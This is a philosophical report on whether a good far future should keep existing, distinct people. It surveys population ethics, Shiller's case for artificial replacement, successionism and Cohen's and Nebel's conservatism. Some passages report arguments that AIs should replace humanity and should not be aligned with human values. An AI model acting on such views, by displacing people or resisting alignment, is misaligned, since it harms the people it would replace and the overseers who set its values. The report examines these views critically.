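# Should a good far future keep individual people?

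## What the question asks

Most ethical writing on the far future is about whether humanity will survive and how well its descendants will live. A narrower question is whether that future should still contain individual people, each with their own values, and how much it would matter if it did not. This question applies to a civilization that has avoided disaster, grown rich and secure, and had ages to think and change. It draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people or different people, as well as on theories of value and the philosophy of personal identity.

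The question is difficult because a long period of reflection could change our moral views. Philosophers who want such a period expect present moral views to contain grave errors. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, reprints an interview in which the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, a clever and morally serious man who thought slavery was justified because some people could not otherwise have good lives. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the future could go well, applies the point to the present and claims that any utopia people design today would look abhorrent to their more enlightened descendants. The wish for people, in anything like the present sense, to continue to exist could be another of these errors.

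The online essay *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* imagines videos from two futures. In one, alien AIs promptly replace everything remotely human. In the other, humans have spent a million years growing into "galaxy-beings". Both videos would look senseless to someone alive now, so the essay asks why anyone should strive for the human future. It answers that nobody can judge such a world from a video. A fair judge would have to work through its decisions in the order people made them, hear the arguments and perhaps try the experiences. Someone choosing now should expect a strange human future to contain projects of real worth, and a strange alien one to be mostly meaningless.

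That reply is about humanity and helps less with the question of individual people. The author writes of "[each human]/humanity" doing the growing, as if the two were interchangeable, and allows that a future self may have "merged with others quite fully". A reader could accept the whole argument and still have no view on whether anyone should remain a separate person.

### Three separate claims

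Three claims are easy to confuse here. The *survival claim* is that the particular people alive at the time of the choice should live on. The *individuals claim* is that the future should consist of distinct individuals with separate lives, whoever they are. The *own-values claim* is that each individual should keep values of their own, which may differ from other people's and which they revise by their own judgment.

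A hypothetical schoolteacher hopes that human generations will follow one another for as long as the sun can sustain life. She does not mind that she and everyone she knows will die, if others come after them. She also thinks there is one right way to live and hopes her distant descendants will all adopt it. She accepts the individuals claim and rejects the other two.

Her attitude to death resembles that of the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2024), who does not believe that individuals live on after biological death, but takes it for granted that other people will live on after his own. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he argues that personal survival matters to us less than we tend to suppose, and the survival of humanity more. This claim concerns what people care about, so death can still be a serious loss to the person who dies, and Scheffler grants that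 the impulse to survive is powerful.

The own-values claim implies the individuals claim, because values of one's own need a separate someone to hold them. The survival claim is different, because it covers only a few of the people who might ever live. The essay *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism* roughly estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for hundreds of millions of years and supports ten billion people a century, some 10^16 humans might live on it, about a million times the number alive now. Someone could therefore insist that existing people live on, yet be indifferent to whether the rest of the future contains individuals or a single enormous mind.

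Descriptions of good futures often settle one claim and leave another open. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that does not harm others, and able to choose among many groups and cultures. The individuals claim and the own-values claim both hold there, but the description leaves out whether any of the hundred billion were alive at the start. A reader can find the picture attractive without noticing this omission.

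The individuals claim also needs a rule for whether exact copies count as one individual or many. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) contrasts two worlds of equal size. In Variety, vast numbers of people lead very good and very different lives, while in Homogeneity everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. *The Saturation View some responses* quotes a story in which God says that, on a computational theory of identity, two people whose experience is wholly saturated by bliss are just one person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against that idea in 2006. This report counts two exactly similar lives as two, so Homogeneity satisfies the individuals claim, and any objection to Homogeneity has to rest on the sameness of its lives.

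### Terms

Something has *final value* if it has value for its own sake and not for what it leads to. Money is good for what it buys, but most people think a friendship would be good even if nothing further came of it. It is easy to argue that individuals are useful, because people who disagree explore more options and catch one another's mistakes. Forethought considers whether variety, too, matters only because it helps exploration and learning, or because those who are unsure what has value should hedge. If individuals mattered only because they are useful, a civilization with nothing left to learn would have no reason to keep them. So the dispute is mainly about whether individuals have final value.

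*Impersonal value* counts the same no matter who enjoys it. Other things equal, an hour without toothache adds as much to the world for a stranger as for a friend. Impersonal value depends only on the amounts and kinds of good, so replacing each person with a stranger whose life is equally good would lose none of it.

The best-known impersonal theory is the *total view*, which ranks outcomes by their total well-being. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the formula as N × Q, the number of people times their average well-being. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 both total 1,000, so the total view ranks them as equally good. It counts well-being the same whether it goes to existing people or comes from adding new ones.

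A *person-affecting reason* for or against an act is that the act would be better or worse for a particular person. A doctor has such a reason to cure a patient, because the patient will be better off. A couple deciding whether to conceive a happy child may not, since there is nobody yet for whom things could go better. *Population Ethics* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Some philosophers hold the much stronger view that no outcome can be better than another unless it is better for someone. This restriction has trouble with lives of unrelenting suffering, which seem bad to create even though the people in them would otherwise never have existed. A defender of the survival claim can use person-affecting reasons without accepting this restriction.

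The other terms concern change over time. A person's *idealized values* are what they would value after learning more, thinking longer and growing in ways they endorse. A man who wants his valley dammed for cheap power might change his mind if he got to know the families downstream. People disagree about how far this process should go. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, note that some would revise their preferences after becoming much smarter and spending millions of years in philosophical discussion, while others would keep most of their present moral intuitions and learn only new facts. It is also unclear how anyone would work out what a person's idealized values are.

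The *long reflection* is a proposed, very long period in which a secure civilization works out what is worth doing before it commits itself. In the passage from *The Precipice* that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, Toby Ord imagines people free to take their time over what they "truly desire". In interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill describes perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, with the risk of extinction close to zero and the stars still unsettled. In another interview he suggests a million years. Both periods are short compared with the billions of years that might follow, and he compares the 10,000 years to the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career.

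He hopes that such people would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they do not, he allows for a compromise that gives part of civilization to art and ordinary flourishing and large parts to other values, such as pure bliss. The procedure does not guarantee anyone's survival. 10,000 years is about four hundred generations, so at ordinary lifespans nobody who began the debate would live to see it end.

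*Value drift* is change in what a person or civilization values that its earlier values did not direct or endorse. For example, the monks of a monastery founded to feed the poor might, over three centuries, come to care mostly about its vineyard, though no abbot ever decided on this. Growth can change people just as much. A child may become a mathematician or a composer, and in either case think the other path would have been much worse. A change is growth rather than drift if the earlier values directed or endorsed it, however large it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society might preserve the values of the early twenty-first century and miss vast moral progress, but also that its values might lose their connection to human values and drift "into worthlessness".

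### What "among the most valuable" can mean

People who care about individuals sometimes count them among the most valuable things a future could contain. This claim can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The claim that individuals are among the most valuable things can be about efficiency, in which case it is true only if few other uses of the same matter and energy produce more value. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if value adds up across separate parcels of resources, there must be some arrangement that yields the most value from each parcel, and the best future would repeat it as often as possible. They leave open whether that arrangement might be as large as a planet that lasts for an epoch or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

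The phrase can also mean that individuals account for a large share of all the value a future could have. Measuring that share requires a scale, and Moorhouse and MacAskill define one using gambles. Extinction without a morally valuable successor scores 0, and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

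On this scale, something can use resources efficiently and still make up a tiny share of the possible value. Roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, and the rest of the universe is not put to very good use, an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of what is possible.

Distinct individuals could also account for a large share of the future's value if value is a product rather than a sum. The same paper suggests that value may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a bad score on any one of them ruins the whole. If five independent factors are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, their average is one half, but their product averages only about 0.03. If the presence of distinct individuals were one of these factors, losing it could remove nearly all the value, however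 happy the future was otherwise.

In the remaining sense, individuals have a claim that limits what anyone may do for the sake of other goods. For example, a man who owes a friend ten pounds should repay him even if a charity would do far more good with the money, and even though the repayment is a negligible share of the world's value. Moral theory has room for such limits, since, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, a view can rank every outcome from worst to best without always recommending the best one.

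Existing people are perhaps a millionth of those who could live on Earth alone, so on the total view their survival could hardly be a large share of what is at stake unless their lives became extraordinarily long or good. If the survival claim is read as a limit, it does not depend on their numbers in this way. Even on the total view, a small share can still be important. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that scoring futures as fractions of the best makes low-scoring ones sound barren, when even the present world with all its harm and pain removed might score very low.

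### Three example futures

This report uses three imagined futures as test cases. In the *keeping future*, existing people live on and change as they choose, perhaps alongside many newcomers. In the *replacing future*, beings with better lives painlessly replace them. In the *converging future*, nobody is killed, but some process gradually changes existing people until they all hold the same ideal set of values.

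| | Existing people live on | Distinct individuals | Values of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping | Yes | Yes, unless people choose to merge | Yes |
| Replacing | No | Yes, if the successors are separate beings | Depends on the successors |
| Converging | Disputed | Yes, by head count | No |

The replacement is assumed to be painless because fear and suffering would be bad on almost any view. Without them, the only remaining objection is that existing people are gone. What replaces them could resemble either Variety or Homogeneity, so objecting to identical successors does not by itself defend the survival claim.

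The converging future is marked "disputed" in the first column because no one dies on any particular day, yet each person may end up with little in common with who they were at the start. Whether that counts as living on depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

People in the keeping future might reflect for a million years, each in their own way, and all arrive at the same values, so agreement alone does not put a world in the converging row. They would still hold those values as their own, and any of them could have reached different ones. In the converging future, the ideal set of values is fixed as the end point, and the process keeps changing anyone who would have stopped short of it.

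## The case for letting better lives replace existing people

If the value of a future depends only on how well the lives in it go, it is hard to see why existing people should have a special place in it. Suppose a civilization could create beings with better lives than its own members have, but has room for only one of the two populations. A defender of replacement will say that already being here doesn't give the existing people a stronger claim. If the successors had come first, nobody would think it an improvement to replace them with people whose lives were worse. Favoring whoever arrived first looks like partiality, much like favoring one's own family or country. That may be fine in private life, but it seems a poor basis for deciding who should exist in the future.

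### Impartiality and replaceability

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, gave a classic statement of impartiality in *The Methods of Ethics*. He held that from "the point of view of the Universe" one individual's good is no more important than any other's. That principle alone could be limited to people who exist, but Sidgwick also thought a population should grow until its total happiness is as large as possible, as the total view implies. He therefore counted happiness even when a choice determines who will exist to enjoy it. However, he granted that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and he never found a conclusive argument against someone who cares only about their own happiness.

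Peter Singer, in *Practical Ethics*, applied the total view to killing. If a hen with a pleasant life dies painlessly, and another hen that would not otherwise have existed has an equally pleasant life in her place, the total is unchanged. Beings are *replaceable* if a new life can make up for the loss of an old one in this way. In a passage that the utilitarian philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell quotes in *Value Receptacles*, Singer says that sentient beings, on this view, are like containers, and it does not matter if one breaks so long as its contents go into another without spilling.

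Singer did not think that people are as replaceable as hens, because a self-aware being has preferences about its own future, and death thwarts them. But the successors would have preferences too, and more of theirs might be satisfied. Singer therefore considered treating each new preference as a debt, so that satisfying it only cancels the debt. New people's satisfied preferences could then never make up for the thwarted preferences of the dead. However, on this view creating even a very happy child would be a net negative, because nobody satisfies every preference they have.

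### Shiller's argument

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction to make way for artificial creatures with better lives. His argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and creativity.
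2. It will be comparatively easy to build these minds without human failings such as ageing, cruelty and self-defeating desires.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Artificial creatures could live much better lives than humans and make more efficient use of the same land, energy and materials.
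5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort.

Shiller claims that replacement is the "good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial children in place of biological ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. He leaves open whether anyone has a duty to do this, and allows that people may have a right to natural children.

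Shiller admits that he cannot properly defend the first premise. He says only that if artificial parts can function as neurons do, there is little reason to doubt that people could build creatures that act like humans, and considerable pressure to think that such creatures would also have experiences. He finds it "very reasonable" to hold that nobody could ever know whether they did. A civilization with ages to investigate might find out. Even if it could not, someone could still ask what would be right if the successors were conscious.

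Some object that artificial lives could not be much better than ours because imperfection gives human life its depth. Shiller replies that humans are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery by chance. Parents do not teach their children to manage money badly to make them value solvency more later. And if some obstacles do improve a life, designers could include those and leave out the rest. This reply seems right, at least against the idea that human limits are the best ones available.

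A more serious objection is that people could improve themselves. Shiller answers that human bodies are hard to fix, that genes and environment interact in complex ways, and that artificial intelligence is advancing faster than psychology. These points concern the next century or so and matter little for a civilization that has had a million years to work on ageing and cruelty. He also argues that human bodies need food and space, which artificial creatures might not, so replacement would make resources go further.

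Shiller derives his Future Beneficence Principle from a more familiar one. Most people think it wrong to enrich ourselves through pollution that does far greater harm to later generations. Yet a policy on pollution also changes who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who suffer from it may owe their existence to it. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Shiller concludes that the wrong must lie in choosing a lower level of well-being over a higher one. If so, we should have equally good reason to choose the higher level when we can. He adds that most far-reaching policies do some harm in the distant future, so nearly all of them would be wrong if only harms counted.

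This is a strong argument about choosing between possible generations. The pollution case works because no particular person is worse off. In the replacing future, existing people die when they could have lived on, and each of them is worse off. So someone can fully accept Shiller's principle and still reject that future.

Shiller's argument also requires that the loss to existing people be "comparatively low". People who will die at eighty anyway lose little if their successors are artificial. In the keeping future, however, existing people would otherwise live for ages, so replacement would take nearly everything from each of them. Shiller does not count such a loss as low just because others gain more, since he requires that humanity can go extinct in relative comfort. His conclusion is therefore about what kind of children people should have. If existing people stopped ageing, they could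 follow his advice fully and still be alive a million years later, among artificial descendants.

Shiller also considers whether humans are worth keeping for the sake of diversity. He grants that filling the Earth with identical creatures would lose something of value, but he thinks designers could produce more variety than exists among humans. If the species itself has value, he suggests keeping "a token number" of humans in small communities. Any humans would serve that purpose, so the suggestion gives existing people no particular claim to be kept.

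Shiller says that readers may take the argument as a *reductio*, a reason to reject one of its assumptions because the conclusion is unacceptable. He expects them to resist the possibility of artificial minds, the idea that human value is replaceable, and the idea that we owe much to future generations. Readers could also resist the argument by distinguishing future people from existing people who could live on, which does not require denying obligations to the future.

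### What the total view adds up

Unlike Shiller's principle, the total view has no condition about how much existing people lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten billion existing people could each live another million years at 10 units of well-being a year. Ten billion successors could use the same resources to live for the same period at 12 units a year.

| Future | People | Units per person per year | Total over a million years |
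|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping, existing people stay as they are | 10 billion | 10 | 1.0 × 10^17 |
| Keeping, existing people improve their lives | 10 billion | 12 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Replacing | 10 billion | 12 | 1.2 × 10^17 |

If existing people stay as they are, the replacing future comes out 20% ahead. The sum counts their deaths as a loss of ten million units each, and the bottom row excludes all 10^17 units they would have had. But each successor gains twelve million, which more than makes up for the loss. The sum does not account for the fact that the losers and the gainers are different people.

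If existing people can raise their own lives to 12, as in the middle row, the two futures are equally good on the total view. The view favours replacement only where successors can reach a level that existing people cannot, or can reach the same level with fewer resources.

Uncertainty about consciousness also reduces the advantage of replacement. If unconscious successors would have no well-being, replacement at 12 is better than keeping at 10 only when the chance that the successors are conscious is above 10/12, or about 83%. A larger advantage would lower that threshold. If the resources for one person could support a hundred successors at 12 units each, a 1% chance would be enough.

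A utilitarian can also count death as a harm beyond the future happiness it prevents. Chappell points out that most of us would not think it good for someone to die in the prime of life and be replaced by a marginally happier person. He suggests that death is also bad in itself when it thwarts a person's plans and projects. In the example above, this extra harm would have to exceed two million units per person to reverse the result, equal to 200,000 years of life at the existing level. Over a billion years, it would have to exceed 200 million years of such life. A fixed penalty for death can therefore outweigh the gain from slightly better successors over a short period, but not over the periods at issue here. The harm might grow with the gain if people's projects became as long as their lives. Even then, there would be little extra harm in the death of someone who had finished everything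 they set out to do.

The paper *Eigenism* (2026) rejects simply adding up well-being. It describes a "temptation of replacement", in which the resources for one fragile human life could support many contented digital minds. In its extreme example, a hundred trillion barely happy AIs have more combined happiness than human civilization. The paper argues that well-being has moral weight only when it is connected to a community, and that generic minds divide the credit for whatever they have in common. This would block replacement by vast numbers of near-copies. It would protect existing people less if their successors were highly distinctive and formed a close community of their own, because the same test could then favour the successors.

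### The Difficult Question

Shiller's gradual extinction avoids the hardest version of the choice, which Baum and Owe (2022) call the Difficult Question. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, a preprint from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, they ask whether humans should take an opportunity to replace themselves with something superior "in all morally relevant respects" if doing so meant that all humans would die.

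Baum and Owe think it is plausible that humans are not the best possible arrangement of matter by most moral standards, because evolution shaped humans for reproduction, not moral value. They imagine a genie that can rearrange the reachable universe within the laws of physics but cannot do its own moral reasoning. If people asked it to maximize welfare, it might begin by turning their bodies into something better at having welfare. The intuition that we should make things better when we can supports letting it do so. Baum and Owe weigh this against the intuitions that human extinction would be an immense loss and that it is unfair to ask people to bring about their own deaths and those of everyone they love.

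They also observe that the difficulty is largely about whichever living beings exist when the question comes up, rather than about humans as such. Someone who gives no special weight to the human species can still be troubled by it, and so can someone who values only other animals. This weakens the charge of speciesism (favouring a species merely because it is that species), since a person can object to the death of everyone alive without caring what species they belong to.

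If it matters morally that existing people live on, then no replacement that requires their deaths can be superior in *all* morally relevant respects. The question makes sense only if "superior" refers to the qualities of the replacement, such as its happiness or wisdom. The two sides disagree about whether those qualities are enough to justify replacing people.

Baum and Owe propose preserving the Earth and its surroundings for existing life and optimizing the rest of the reachable universe. They find the case for this strong but not definitive, and say they cannot definitively reject the argument for optimizing everything.

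### Successionism

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity. Its defenders offer several arguments, only some of which concern better lives. Sigal Samuel's Vox report *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. Because they think AIs could become our moral superiors, they consider it wrong to hold AIs back or align them with human values, even to prevent human extinction.

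This argument depends on having reasons to expect that more intelligent minds will be morally better. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) sets out three premises behind the belief that any highly intelligent agent would be moral. One is that humans would benefit if AIs acted on the true moral claims. Hendrycks calls it "folly" to bet humanity's future on all three premises. Successionists can give up the premise about benefiting humans, since they accept that humans may disappear, but their argument still depends on moral truths existing and on AIs finding and acting on them.

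In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that evolved things tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He defines a thing's descendants as similar future things that it causes to exist and that share its tendencies. Pebbles that a kicked pebble sets rolling count as its descendants, though not very worthy ones. He considers AIs much worthier descendants of humans because they inherit human culture and could carry it on indefinitely.

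Hanson judges how worthy a descendant is by how much it inherits, how much support it needs, how little it hurts other descendants and how widely it is likely to spread. He does not include how well its life goes, so a thriving lineage of unconscious machines could score highly. His premise is also about what evolved creatures tend to do, which does not settle what anyone ought to do. A commenter on the essay adds that people rarely give moral weight to descendants merely as descendants, and care instead about humanity in general and the particular people they know.

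Other defenders want something of humanity to last. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind differing opinions about AI risk, finds four speakers who argue that AI can carry Earth-origin life and the human legacy beyond the Earth. A related argument is that AI-led missions would carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule, which could preserve a great deal about humanity without keeping anyone alive. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took this as support for replacing humanity. Musk did not say in the post what would happen to people afterwards.

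Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of these movements, thinks the word "successionism" is too narrow. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres separates people who want new AIs to displace humans from a larger group who want humans to turn into a new kind of being, for example by moving their minds into computers. Members of the second group often reject successionism. The distinction matters for existing people, who would be gone in the first case but might live on in the second, depending on how much change a person can survive. Torres also argues that such beings would be unlikely to keep ordinary humans around, because humans would be useless to them and use up resources. This prediction could be true even if these beings ought to keep humans around.

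Both sides have an unflattering explanation for the other's beliefs. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, argues that people who build AI feel a painful tension between their work and its dangers, so they are drawn to ideas that make them heroes on the right side of history. Shiller says that creatures attached to their own existence will naturally resist his conclusion, just as people favour their own sex or race. Both explanations may be partly true, and they give each side a reason to check its thinking, but neither shows whether replacement would be good.

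The writer Scott Alexander takes a more conditional position in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He could accept AIs as heirs if they were conscious, since a universe without consciousness might be a total loss. He would be more willing to if they were clearly distinct individuals, and he worries that many copies of one system working together might be closer to a hive mind than to a nation. He also hopes they would have art, philosophy and curiosity, which ruthless optimization for a single goal could remove. He does not expect humans to avoid the issue by merging with AI by default.

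Even if AIs met all these conditions, Alexander would have a reservation. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. Almost everyone would still want humanity to defend itself if it could, and he does not think this is bigotry. He argues that rights to life, liberty and property take priority, so he would be most willing to accept successors who did not replace us by force.

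In Alexander's case, making the aliens happier does not make their invasion acceptable, so the quality of successors' lives cannot be the only thing that matters. However, the case does not show that it would be bad for humanity to step aside by choice. The replacing future is painless by definition, but the definition doesn't require that people agree to it. On Alexander's view, it would be much harder to accept if they did not. He adds that the kind of AIs he would be comfortable handing the future to "won't appear by default".

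### People as containers

Singer's image of the container has become a standard objection to utilitarianism. When someone has a painful tooth pulled, the later benefit makes up for the pain because it goes to the same person. John Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to society as a whole, and so do not take seriously "the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that there are only separate people, with no larger social being that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good. Someone sacrificed for others gets nothing back and has no other life to live. Replacement is an especially clear case of this, because the people sacrificed are gone when the benefits arrive.

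Utilitarians reply that almost everyone accepts some trade-offs between people. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer on taxing high earners to help people in need. Anyone who supports such a tax agrees that it is sometimes right to make one person worse off to benefit another, so the separateness of persons cannot give everyone a veto over every trade-off. This is a fair answer to the broadest form of the objection, but a high earner goes on living after paying the tax, unlike a person who is replaced.

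One of the two worries that Chappell separates behind the container image in *Value Receptacles* is that utilitarians care about happiness and only incidentally about the people who have it. This would be true of someone whose basic goal was to fill the universe with pleasure. But a utilitarian can instead hold that pleasure is good because it is good for the person who feels it. Suppose both became convinced that some pain was good for a man named Bob. The person who wants to fill the universe with pleasure would still want to remove the pain, but the utilitarian would no longer have Bob's welfare as a reason to remove it.

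The other worry is that utilitarians treat people as *fungible*, or interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie, who has two poison victims in front of her and enough antidote for one. Total well-being comes out the same whichever she saves, so she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. He agrees that something has gone badly wrong with Connie, because she cares only about the total, and each victim matters to her only as a part of it.

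His solution, which he calls *token-pluralistic utilitarianism*, is to give each person's welfare separate final value, so that Sally's happiness and Bob's are two distinct goods of equal weight. A utilitarian who holds this view would be torn between the victims, because each choice abandons something that matters. If she lets one person suffer a harm so that another can have a larger benefit, she should still regret the harm for the first person's sake, even though the benefit outweighs it. By contrast, someone who invests five dollars to get ten has nothing to regret, because both sums serve the single end of having more money.

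This answers the charge that utilitarians must see people as mere containers. But it does not protect existing people from replacement, because the weights stay the same. In the worked example, the replacing future still scores 1.2 × 10^17 against 1.0 × 10^17. Connie would have regarded the change as a simple gain, while a utilitarian of Chappell's kind would regret each of ten billion separate losses and still choose the replacement. In the comments on Chappell's *equal vs identical value* (2009), a reader observed that "people may be replaceable without being (mere) receptacles", and Chappell agreed.

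Chappell's account may support a stronger claim. On his account, we can care about an existing person for their own sake, but not about a merely possible person. He says we can still want a happy child to exist, but more for the world's sake than for the child's. In considering the replacing future, we would therefore be weighing ten billion particular people, each of whom matters in their own right, against a general wish for the world to contain better lives. It would be natural to conclude that the particular people should count for more.

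Chappell does not draw that conclusion in *Value Receptacles*. He grants that failing someone who will exist anyway differs morally from failing to create someone happier, but he thinks the difference lies in what we should regret, not in what we should do. In a footnote he leaves open whether we should prefer benefiting actual people to creating new, happier ones. He thinks respect for the separateness of persons does not require this preference, though it may be plausible on other grounds. His later view, which combines two kinds of reason, takes up the question. Another possible ground is G. A. Cohen's bias towards existing value, which supports keeping valuable things because they already exist.

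## The case for keeping valuable things that already exist

Suppose a sculptor offers to melt down a museum's fine bronze statue and cast a slightly better one from the metal. Most people would hesitate. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen began to defend the attitude behind that hesitation, a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. His *value conservatism* is a view about how to treat valuable things, not a party programme. If the bias is right for people as well as statues, existing people have a claim to be kept that the last section's sums of well-being left out.

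### Cohen's three ideas

Cohen's main idea is that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not merely for the value it contains. His example is the statue. In a passage that Nebel (2021) quotes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Cohen says that anyone who happily swaps it for a somewhat better one has treated it as a mere vessel of aesthetic value. Critics of utilitarianism similarly object that it treats people as mere containers of value. Cohen's complaint extends that objection to everything with final value.

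Cohen's second idea is that people value things because of their own relation to them. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, recalls that Cohen was fond of an old pencil eraser. He did not think it was particularly good, and nobody else had a reason to keep it, but he had a reason not to trade it in.

The third idea is that people should accept some things as given, because not everything can or should be shaped to our aims. Cohen thought that wanting mastery over everything was "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane", and gave the example of a man who slowly replaces his flesh with artificial parts. This idea may not support keeping existing people alive, because ageing and death are among the things that people have always had to accept, and the keeping future ends both.

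Cohen claims, in the wording of *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), that there is a reason to preserve some valuable things even if other, more valuable things could replace them. Other reasons can outweigh this one, so a conservative can give up the statue for a far better one, or to save a life.

Cohen based the claim on people's reactions to cases, but *Conservatism Reconsidered* argues that his cases fit ordinary views of value just as well. Someone who refuses to melt the statue, for example, might still be preferring the better thing, because its age and history make it more valuable than the new one would be. The paper offers a cleaner test called Mirrored Histories. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed and is destroyed at a certain moment. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. The past and future are both infinite, so neither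 history contains more of it. Anyone who prefers the second history seems to think that destruction is bad apart from any loss in the amount of value.

Quigley grants that some people will have this preference, but doubts that it explains much. Cohen thought that everyone sane is conservative to some degree, yet a person who says that only the length of time matters does not seem insane. That is a fair point about a statue, but if the choice is about a woman who enjoys her life, most people would surely prefer the history in which she never dies, and for her sake. Nobody prefers anything for a statue's sake in quite that way, so the case for keeping people may have a different basis from the case for keeping art.

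### Nebel's three versions

The philosopher Jacob Nebel distinguishes three kinds of conservatism that differ in what they protect and why. He calls Cohen's version *existential conservatism*, the view that if an existing thing has final value, we have reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something of equal or greater value.

Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but he denies that this makes it wrong to swap one for another. Suppose someone treasures a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and loses it in acquiring another of her dresses that is equally valuable in the same way. The owner may care about each dress for its own sake and still have little to regret. Cohen needs another reason why respecting a thing requires keeping it, and Nebel does not find one in his argument.

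Existential conservatism also applies to too many things. Sandcastles and chalk drawings on a pavement can have final value, but we have no reason to preserve them forever. Someone enjoying a pleasant sensation has no reason to hold on to it when a slightly more pleasant one is available.

Cohen's principle also has odd implications for things already lost. Nebel imagines that All Souls, Cohen's college at Oxford, has just admitted undergraduates, started hosting children's birthday parties and become a Christian rock label. A conservative would presumably want the fellows to reverse all this if they could. But as long as the new college has some final value, the principle gives them a reason to keep it and no reason to restore the old one.

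*Attitudinal conservatism*, which Nebel attributes to Samuel Scheffler, is the view that valuing something worth valuing gives us reason to preserve it. Valuing involves attachment, and nobody can be attached to a thing that does not exist yet, so existing things have an advantage over their possible replacements. Pleasant sensations lack this protection because people want them without growing attached to any one of them.

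Nebel objects that this version covers too little. He does not value opera, Slavic literature or other people's children, but he has some reason not to let them be destroyed. We would also have reason to preserve a great ecosystem that nobody appreciated, or a beautiful planet that nobody had ever seen.

This gap matters over long periods. Suppose that after ten thousand years of reflection a civilization has stopped caring about its oldest members and values only the successors it plans to create. The oldest members may still value their own lives and one another. But at the point when they most need protection, attitudinal conservatism gives the decision-makers no reason of their own to keep them.

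Nebel's own proposal, *object-affecting conservatism*, is that if a thing has status-value, we have reason to preserve it when and because its preservation is good for it. This principle combines two kinds of value. A thing has *status-value* if it is worth caring about for its own sake. Separately, things can go well or badly *for* it, and each person's good is a distinct quantity that can't be merged with anyone else's. Nebel rejects the impersonal view, on which goodness is a single quantity, like mass, and replacing one person with another whose life contains as much good loses no more than swapping one three-gram object for another.

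The principle applies only to things that have a good of their own and are worth caring about for their own sake. The Nazi Party meets the first condition, since things can go well or badly for it, but it is not worth caring about for its own sake, so nobody has a reason of this kind to preserve it. Nobody has such a reason to preserve a pleasant sensation either, because it has no good of its own.

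Many philosophers independently accept that coming into existence cannot be better for a person than never existing, and the principle favours existing things because of this claim. Keeping an existing woman alive can therefore be good for her in a way that creating a merely possible woman cannot be good for the woman created. Nebel argues that staying alive can still be better for someone than dying, even though the dead do not exist either, because the comparison is between two whole lives. A woman who dies at eighty may have had a better life than if she had died at forty, and we can want the better life for her sake.

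Nebel is inclined to apply this principle widely, and thinks it plausible that grinding up a sculpture is bad for the sculpture. Readers who doubt this can still accept the principle for people, where he thinks it is most plausible. We don't need a special theory to see how death can be bad for someone who would have gone on living happily.

### What the principle does for people

When applied to people, Nebel's reason is person-affecting and directly supports the survival claim. We have reason to preserve people because death would be bad for them, and it matters that they already exist because only existing people can lose their lives. This also explains why the statue felt like a weaker case. Quigley wonders whether this reason still needs to be called conservatism, since one could just as well say that such beings have moral claims or rights. That seems right, and it means the case for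 keeping people does not need Cohen's more general thesis about statues and colleges, but it does not weaken Nebel's reason.

The principle gives little support to the individuals claim, because it gives us no reason to create more people. It also protects people only while continuing to live is good for them. Nebel notes that a song or a conversation can have a proper end, after which prolonging it does it no good, and that on some views the same is true of lives. On such a view, we would have no conservative reason to keep someone alive for a million years if her life had reached its proper end after two hundred.

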